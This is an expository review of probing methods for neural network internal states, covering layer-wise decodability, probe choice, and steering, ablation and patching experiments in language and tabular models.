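Averages are also fairly robust to mislabelled examples. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image networks on data with some labels replaced at random. They fitted several probes to each layer using the same corrupted labels and scored them against the correct labels. The probes included logistic regression, nearest centroid, LDA and nearest neighbours.

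The probes' accuracies were broadly similar, and none was consistently the most accurate across layers and noise levels. In the convolutional networks, the centroid probe was generally more accurate than the logistic probe. A third kind of probe fits a subspace to the states of each class and picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the new state. In one network trained on handwritten digits and one larger image network, it was more accurate than the centroid and logistic probes at most layers when the noise was moderate.

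*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, shows that the ranking of the probes changes with depth. In some networks, the subspace probe beat the logistic probe in the later layers and lost to it in the earlier ones. In other networks, including ResNet-18, the pattern was reversed. The follow-up used mostly the same networks as the earlier study, so it isn't independent evidence.

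A ranking that flips with depth affects a layer curve more than a constant gap does. In the first group of networks, the logistic probe does relatively well in early layers and would tend to give an earlier onset than the subspace probe. In the second group, it would tend to give a later one. But Ketha and Ramaswamy prove that the subspace probe's scores depend on squares and products of the numbers in the state. The subspace probe is therefore not linear, and this flip is weak evidence about how centroid and logistic probes compare.

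Their closest equivalent to a centroid probe represents each class by one direction and picks the class whose direction is nearest in angle. When many labels were wrong, it almost always beat the logistic probe late in training. With few wrong labels, it still did better in most layers.

A short calculation shows why wrong labels do limited damage to centroids. Suppose the answers are equally common, and a share $p$ of the labels is replaced at random. The expected centroid of answer $a$ becomes

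$$\tilde c_a=(1-p)\,c_a+p\,\bar h ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all states. Much as with Rana's centroids grouped by correct answer, the differences between centroids get shorter but keep their directions. What the probe loses is precision. At $p=0.8$ the differences are a fifth as long, and the probe needs at least 25 times as many examples to estimate them with the same relative error. A logistic probe with little or no penalty has a further problem, because it adjusts its weights to fit the wrong labels too.

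In a study of chosen answers, labels can be wrong because a script misreads the model's replies or because the researcher uses the correct answer in place of the chosen one. Mistakes of the second kind are systematic. A model that doesn't know where someone comes from may guess "France" far more often than "Chile", which shifts the centroids in particular directions instead of shrinking them evenly.

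### A jump in a logistic curve

A sudden rise in decodability might be specific to centroid probes, as it was in the earlier two-layer example, where a drop in unrelated noise caused it. If the curves from logistic probes always rose smoothly, we would have reason to suspect that Rana's jump had a similar cause.

Probe accuracy doesn't always rise smoothly across layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied three transformers that work on tables. Each model receives labeled rows (context rows) and predicts the labels of other rows (query rows) without further training. The researchers fitted L2 logistic probes to each layer on 49 datasets, using each row's true class as the label.

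In TabPFNv2, whose 12 layers are numbered from 0, the probes averaged 47% accuracy at layer 8 and 78% at layer 9. Always guessing the most common class would score about 50%, and the model scores about 85%. Any fixed threshold between 50% and 78% puts the onset at layer 9, as does the half-rise rule.

Two other measurements change at the same layer. In TabPFNv2, attention from query rows to context rows is most concentrated at layer 9 on all 49 datasets. Biloš and colleagues also built a readout that doesn't use the state, but takes a vote over the context rows' labels, weighted by the query row's attention to each row. The vote first closely matches the model's predictions at layer 9. When the researchers forced attention at that layer to be uniform, the model's accuracy dropped from 87% to 49%.

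Attention moves the answer to the position where the model uses it, as in the account of factual recall that Rana cites. If most of this transfer happens in one layer, we would expect any probe that can read the result to show a sharp rise.

The way the researchers split the data may have made the jump larger. Their main text describes fitting the probes on context rows and testing them on query rows. The model is given the labels of the context rows but not those of the query rows, so a probe at an early layer could learn to rely on the supplied label and then fail on query rows. The 47% at layer 8, slightly worse than guessing the most common class, is consistent with this. An appendix instead describes a split within the context rows, which would avoid the mismatch. The attention results don't depend on the probes, so they support layer 9 whichever split was used.

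Not every model has a jump. In TabICLv2, a nearest-neighbour classifier already scores 82% on the output of the first of 12 main layers, compared with 86% for the complete model. Before these layers, another part of the network condenses each row into a single vector. The two models are about equally accurate, so the shape of a layer curve depends on how a model reaches its answer as well as on its accuracy.

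The study doesn't compare centroid and logistic probes layer by layer on TabPFNv2, so it shows that a logistic probe's curve can jump, but not that a centroid probe's curve would jump at the same layer.

### When accuracy falls before the output

Biloš and colleagues also applied four kinds of readout to late states of all three models on the same 49 datasets. The linear readout is a newly fitted logistic classifier.

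| Readout | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | 85.4% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Attention vote | 80.4% | 47.0% | 81.5% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 85.6% | 78.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 52.3% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| Linear classifier | 61.7% | 85.9% | 77.6% |

The gap between centroid and linear readouts is less than one point in two of the models and more than nine points in the third, so no single correction could convert a centroid curve into a logistic one, even for models that perform the same task equally well.

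In TabPFNv2, both readouts are also far below the model's own accuracy. The linear classifier scores 62% near the output, although a logistic probe scored 78% at layer 9. The model is unlikely to have lost the answer in between, since its own predictions are 85% accurate. A small neural network did only about 1.6 points better than the linear classifier, so allowing a curved boundary closes little of the gap, at least with this amount of data. The model learned its final readout from a huge number of tables, while each probe learns from one table with at most 2,000 rows.

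Avidan and colleagues found a similar decline in language models. In Qwen3-32B, the centroid probe is most accurate at layer 61 of 64, and then loses almost ten points:

| Layer | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.1% | 54.2% | 55.7% | 56.6% | 55.3% | 52.8% | 47.0% |

The model computes its prediction from the state at layer 64, so the drop there is more likely a failure of the centroid probe than a loss of information. At that layer, the scatter lies more along the directions of rival words and less along the direction of the correct one. Training an SVM at each of these layers would show whether a fitted probe avoids the decline, but the comparison covers only one layer per model.

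This affects any rule based on the peak. In a model whose last few layers rearrange states to suit the unembedding matrix, a centroid probe will peak before the end even if the answer is most definite in the last layer. The half-rise rule is less affected, because a missed late improvement changes the threshold by only half the size of that improvement.

Mishra and colleagues compared a logistic probe with the probabilities that each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply, using the same prompts and labels for both. In the two larger models, these probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as the probe did, with AUCs within 0.01 of each other. In the two smaller models, the probe's AUC was higher by 0.04 to 0.05. In the larger models, the probe may be reading little more than the verdict that the model is about to give.

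The logit lens, which applies the output layer to the states at earlier layers, is a riskier readout because it is unreliable there. The first version of Rana's *The Shape of Wisdom* used it to track the answers through the layers and found that 42% of the trajectories were correct but unstable. This seems different from the sharp jump in the second version, but some of the instability could come from the logit lens. Running the logit lens and the centroid probe on the same prompts would show how much.

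### How well the data pick out one layer

Even once the probe is chosen, several layers may be almost equally good. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had two large models reason through moral dilemmas in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, according to how much the step drew on each. The researchers then trained linear probes at each of 81 layers to predict this division from the state at the step's last token.

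The researchers measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual divisions are identical. The baseline always predicts the typical division for that step.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Lowest error | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Best layer | 63 | 17 |
| Layers within 0.005 of the lowest error | 26 | 14 |

In the Llama model, the error is 0.1241 at layer 50 and 0.1234 at layer 63. The test set had 75 dilemmas, so replacing a few of them could easily have reversed the order. The 26 layers with errors within 0.005 of the lowest all achieve at least 86% of the best layer's improvement over the baseline, so naming only layer 63 describes the curve poorly.

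Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also suggest reasons why Llama would represent moral theories late and Qwen early. The contrast is weaker than it looks from the numbers 63 and 17, because the fitting failed at 23 of Qwen's late layers. The error there was above 1 and in one case reached 11.8, far worse than the baseline. The researchers attribute this to unstable optimisation and draw no conclusions from those layers. Without usable results there, we can't tell whether Qwen has a second, later region where the probes would do just as well.

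A centroid probe can't fail in this way, because fitting it involves no search. Standardising the states before fitting would probably have helped the linear probes, since a step size that suits small values can be much too large for the bigger values common in late layers. When a fitted probe's curve suddenly collapses near the output, the first thing to check is whether the fitting converged.

The same curves show that the onset can come well before the peak. At layer 1, the Qwen probe already has an error of 0.148, which is 61% of the way from the baseline to the best score. A rule based on half the total improvement would put the onset at layer 1 or earlier, at least 16 layers before the peak. In Llama, the probe reaches 36% of its total improvement by layer 6. The target is a mixture of moral theories in text that the model has already written, so early decodability isn't surprising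 and doesn't show when a model chooses an answer.

In Mishra and colleagues' study, the 95% confidence interval of the best layer overlapped those of a median of eight layers. They probed every second layer, or 13 to 17 per model, so about half of the probed layers were candidates. This criterion is too generous because, with 200 test statements, each interval extends about 0.06 in AUC on either side, so two layers can overlap even if one is 0.1 worse. Both layers are also scored on the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores. A better method is to resample the questions and recompute the difference between the two layers each time, which would probably leave fewer than eight candidates.

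The best layer also varied with the style of the text. When Mishra and colleagues chose one layer per model for its AUC on textbook prose, the probes' AUC was 0.160 lower on the other three styles. When they chose the best layer separately for each style, the drop was 0.095. Part of that improvement is optimistic bias, because they picked each layer by its score on the test questions. The rest would mean that the best layer for reading an answer differs between textbook prose and a clinical note.

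A large sample can locate a peak more precisely. For Qwen3-32B, Avidan and colleagues had at least 320,000 examples, which gives each layer's accuracy a standard error of about 0.1 points, or somewhat more because many words come from the same story. Layer 61's lead of 0.9 points over layer 60 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But so small a difference matters little in practice, and the SVM might well have peaked at another layer.

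TabPFNv2's logistic curve, by contrast, rises by 31 points in one layer, so a modest change of probe or ordinary sampling noise would probably not move the onset. For flatter curves, a range such as "layers 45 to 70 come within one point of the best" would be more informative than a single layer. Researchers need to fix the tolerance (one point in this example) before looking at the results, because a wider one always produces a longer list of layers.

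## Changing the state to test whether the model uses it

A layer curve shows where a probe can read the answer. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers change the state at one layer and run the later layers as usual. If those layers rely on what the probe reads, the reply should change in a predictable way.

*Steering* adds a vector to the state. *Ablation* removes something from it, usually its component along one direction. *Activation patching* replaces it with the state from the same layer of a different run.

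### Moving a state to another answer's centroid

Rana used steering to try to correct wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "Chile" to the Ponce question. At one layer, Rana changes the state $h$ to

$$h'=h+(c_{\text{right}}-c_{\text{given}}),$$

where $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid for "Chile" and $c_{\text{right}}$ the centroid for "Argentina". The state keeps its offset from the centroid, so whatever is particular to this question stays in place. The centroids come from the training questions, without whitening, and the moves are tried on test questions. Rana makes the change once, at the answer position, and the model then writes its reply.

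Rana tested the moves on 121 to 233 wrong answers per model, at seven depths: 20%, 35%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the network. Before the onset layer, the moves corrected 0% to 1% of the wrong answers. After it, they corrected more the deeper in the network Rana made them. At 90% depth, they corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. The table compares these results with those of other moves at the same depth.

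| Starting answer | Move | Result counted | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | To the right answer's centroid | Right answer | 83–97% |
| Wrong | Same distance, random direction | Right answer | 2–4% |
| Wrong | To a third answer's centroid | Third answer | 82–95% |
| Right | To another answer's centroid | That other answer | 68–89% |

Moving the state in a random direction changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases, but seldom to the right answer. This control rules out the idea that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The control is fairly weak, though, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every difference between centroids.

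The third-answer control is more informative. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of the wrong answers were near misses, where the right answer was often a close runner-up, so anything that weakened the wrong answer might have led the model to give the right one. A randomly chosen third answer has no such advantage, yet the model gave it in at least 82% of cases, so the centroid determines which answer the model gives.

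### How closely the moves locate the onset

The seven depths are too far apart to show whether states become steerable within a single layer. Rounded to whole layers, they bracket the change as follows:

| Model | Onset of decodability | Last layer tested before onset | First layer tested at or after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 25 | 29 |
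| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The moves start to work within a few layers of the decodability onset but aren't fully effective there. At the onset layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a move of 17% of the state's typical length corrected 36% of wrong answers, although the probe could already read 74% of the answers at that layer. Later layers may still be adding the original answer to the state, where it competes with the new one. This would fit the continued rise in tightness after the onset.

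Early moves might fail only because they are small. The distance between centroids grows through the network, so moves lengthen from 3–5% of the state's length at 20% depth to 42–49% at 90%. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size. At the last depth tested before the onset, full moves are 5–8% of the state's length, and at most 1% of them succeed. At the next depth tested, halved moves are about as long (6–8%) but correct 4–16% of wrong answers. That success rate is low, but half a move takes a typical state only to the midpoint between the two centroids, so even a model that always chose the nearest centroid would switch only about half the time.

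Rana also tried larger early moves, but only in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four models. Before the onset, moves of 17% of the state's length corrected at most 2% of wrong answers, and moves of 44% corrected at most 4%, the same as random moves of that size. The large moves changed up to 28% of replies, so they disturbed the model without steering it toward the correct answer.

### Why early moves fail and late ones succeed

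Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the onset and overwrites anything added earlier, but didn't test this. Layers only add to the residual stream, so "overwriting" would mean that the later contribution cancels or outweighs the earlier one.

A calendar experiment supports this explanation. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters all 144 prompts of the form "Two months from March is". They steered at two tokens. At the last token, they grouped the states by the month the model predicted and added the difference between two months' centroids, much as Rana did. At the token for the starting month, they added the difference between the average states for two starting months.

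Steering the last token had its main effect in roughly the last third of the layers, while steering the starting month's token had its main effect in the first two thirds. The model therefore still depends on information at the month's token in the early layers. The experiment measured how much the scores for the 12 months shifted, not whether the reply changed, so its effects aren't directly comparable with Rana's percentages.

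Alternatively, the early centroids might differ for reasons unrelated to how the model later represents the answer. Before the onset, a probe might rely on hints from the subject's name, and moving a state in the direction of those hints wouldn't be expected to produce "Argentina". To separate the explanations, one could add the difference between the onset layer's centroids to the state several layers earlier. If this produced "Argentina", the early moves probably failed because they were in the wrong direction. Overwriting would become more likely if this failed too.

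Rana acknowledges that a successful move near the output may not show that the model normally uses the centroid. At 90% depth, the move is almost half as long as the state and only three layers of Llama-3.1-8B remain, so the move could produce "Argentina" more or less directly. The third-answer control doesn't rule this out, because a move could produce a third answer just as directly. Rana therefore relies more on the contrast between layers before and after the onset, and on the failure of random moves. A further test would remove the answer words' output directions from each move, as Rana did when measuring decodability, and check whether the move still works.

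### Replacing the whole state

Patching needs no centroid and no choice of direction. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used it to study multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The procedure runs like this:

1. Run the model on a question whose correct option is A, and check that it answers A.
2. Reorder the options so that the correct one is B, run the model again, and check that it answers B. Store the state at the answer position after every layer.
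3. Return to the original prompt, but at one layer replace the state at the answer position with the stored state from that layer.
4. Record the scores of the four letters, and repeat for every layer.

In Olmo 7B, patching before layer 24 of 32 did not change the predicted letter on a simple task about the colours of objects. Patching from layer 24 on switched the prediction to B. On a harder test of sentence completion, patching layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the change at layer 24 to a single attention head. Across the three models, they found that the answer is selected in one to three layers, which they call middle layers, although layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Olmo.

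The chosen letter's logit lens score in the same model rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the state already determined the letter a few layers before the output directions clearly showed it.

But layer 24 is probably not where the model determines which option is correct. The two prompts differ only in the order of their options, so a patch transfers the place or letter of an option rather than new information about colours. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that a model selects an option at earlier tokens and attaches the letter later.

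Other patches support this reading. When Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the options in order but replaced the letters with the numbers 1 to 4, the key layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may supply the option's place in the list and layer 29 its symbol. With unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the correct symbol also prevailed only at layer 29. The layer that patching identifies therefore depends on how the two prompts differ.

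A patch at the last layer is bound to succeed, since the first token of the reply depends only on that state, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which a patch works. Patching also doesn't test a particular probe, because it transfers everything in the state, including information the probe doesn't use. This experiment used only questions the model answered correctly in both versions, so it can't distinguish the chosen answer from the correct one.

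### Two probes can give different directions

Steering and most ablations require choosing a direction, and equally accurate probes can give different ones. In layer 1 of the earlier two-dimensional example, the centroids differ by (2, 2), while the best probe's weights are proportional to (1, 0.01). Suppose we move a state along those weights until the probe's score has changed by the difference between the two centroids' scores. This adds about (2.02, 0.02) to the state. Judged by the probe's score, the state has moved all the way to the other answer, but a model that relied on the second dimension would barely respond.

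Real states show similar differences. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B to medical exam questions and sorted them into three kinds of failure. Directions taken from probe weights classified the failures with 51.2% accuracy, and directions taken from differences between means with 51.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Yet the cosine similarity between corresponding directions was only 0.23 to 0.54. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the two sets of directions are related but far from interchangeable.

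A logistic probe's direction can also change a great deal with the penalty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a state a truth probe relies on in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list of 16,384. They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in logistic probes fitted with different penalties. The overlaps they report imply that a lightly penalised probe shared 23 of its 30 features with the unpenalised one, and that this number fell to 18 and then 4 with stronger penalties.

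Tiwari and colleagues left logistic probes out of their main analysis because of this instability. Theory predicts it, since a stronger penalty moves the weights from the maximum-margin direction towards the difference between centroids. A logistic probe is therefore a poor basis for claims about individual features, unless those claims hold across penalties. It can still measure decodability, which requires accurate predictions but not a unique direction. Accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty, though only on the training data, where high accuracy is easy to reach.

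Their replacement comes from a regression that predicts the state from whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation. With balanced data, the truth part is proportional to the difference between the centroids of true and false statements, which makes that part close to a mass-mean probe. Tiwari and colleagues told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, removed different parts of the state at layer 20 of 42, and counted how often the answer flipped.

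| Removed from the state | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18% |
| 16 features that rank high for both the probe and the model | 12% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the probe | 7% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

A feature ranks high for the model if a small change in it strongly affects the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". The truth direction clearly affects the reply, but the features best aligned with it are not the ones that affect the reply most. Removing the 16 best-aligned features took away 14% of the state's length, compared with 6% for the shared features, but flipped fewer answers.

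In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flipped answers changed from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, despite the instruction to answer incorrectly. A general push towards "False" would produce the same pattern without changing what the model represents about any particular statement.

### A readable error that steering doesn't correct

Liu focused on a failure called *overthinking*, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten sampled attempts but gets it wrong in another attempt after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish overthinking from correct attempts with 81.5% accuracy at layer 17. Distinguishing it from other kinds of error was harder, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

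Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors to the states during generation. Liu tested 29 versions, varying the layer, the strength and the source of the direction, including probe weights and differences between means. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The standard version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along a direction shared by all three kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

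In the versions Liu examined closely, the vectors changed 38% to 56% of the answers, so they did affect the computation. In the two harmful versions, at least twice as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The same code also steered the model towards refusing requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

The contrast with Rana's experiment is smaller than the results suggest. Rana used the right answer to choose each move, so the move supplied the missing information. Liu's vectors point from "wrong" towards "correct" in general and don't specify whether the correct option for a particular patient is B or D. A model could represent that its reasoning has gone wrong, and even use this information, yet still not get the right diagnosis from an added "correctness" vector.

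Timing may matter too, because the error may already be in the text by the time a probe can read the signal. At the end of the prompt, a probe for overthinking was only 54.4% accurate, against 50% for guessing, so the signal develops mostly while the model writes.

Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu gives two explanations that the data can't separate. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs to answer medical questions, or correct reasoning may depend on this direction itself. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. The fixed vectors therefore failed partly because of the method's limits.

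### A probe that follows the answer without driving it

If one cause affects both the probe's reading and the reply, the two can agree closely even though the model doesn't use what the probe reads. Ghosh (2026) reports such a case in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families accepted 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time. Without the persona, they accepted 3% to 6%. The persona also shifted the truth probes' readings towards "true".

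Changing what the model represents as true seems to explain little of the persona's effect on its answer, since removing the truth directions reduced that effect by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences. Ghosh concludes that the persona affects the answer mainly through something else at that position, but tested only linear probes and is less certain of the mechanism than of the effect itself.

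### What a failed intervention shows

Removing a direction often leaves the information in the state, so small effects like these are not strong evidence against a causal role. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a state records the same value $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs $y$ in either case, because the state still contains it.

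Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks trained to keep track of something in a sequence. The tasks included parity (whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far), the combined result of a series of permutations, and the depth of nested brackets. The usual ablation removes the component of the state along the probe's direction $\hat w$, scaled to length 1:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w .$$

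After this change, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, one network lost close to a third of its accuracy even though the refitted probe could still read the depth perfectly. A large drop in the network's accuracy is no better than a small one as evidence that the model needs the information, because it may only show that the model is sensitive to one form of it.

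A stronger test is to keep fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. For parity and permutations, removing a single direction eliminated at most about 5% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. Stopping after one direction would have led to the wrong conclusion that the networks made little use of what the probes read.

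In one run, by contrast, a new probe for parity was at chance after 23 directions were removed, but the model still solved the task. This is much better evidence that the model didn't need the linearly readable information at that layer. It could still have used a nonlinear encoding or recovered the value from other positions.

Complete removal is harder in larger models. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, Jiang removed up to 256 of 768 directions, but only 4 of 16 combinations of model, task and run reached chance. Rana's models have 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, so a similar test would probably have to remove many more directions and use enough questions to estimate them.

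A failed ablation is thus evidence about the particular change made at that layer and token. Refitting the probe on the changed states shows whether the information was still there. For failed steering, a positive control such as Liu's refusal test shows that the method can work, and reading the state again a few layers later would show whether the change survived. Without such checks, a failure could mean that the model doesn't use the representation, that it has a backup copy, that the direction was badly chosen, or that later layers cancelled the change.

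The layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where removing its direction does the most damage. In Pythia, the 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe read depth best at layer 11, the last one, with 98.8% accuracy. Removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where the model lost 30 points on average, although this varied widely between runs. In Mamba, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but the model lost less than one point when the direction was removed there, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Steering only at the layer with the best probe, as Cox and colleagues did before written reasoning, may therefore miss the layer where the model is most sensitive.
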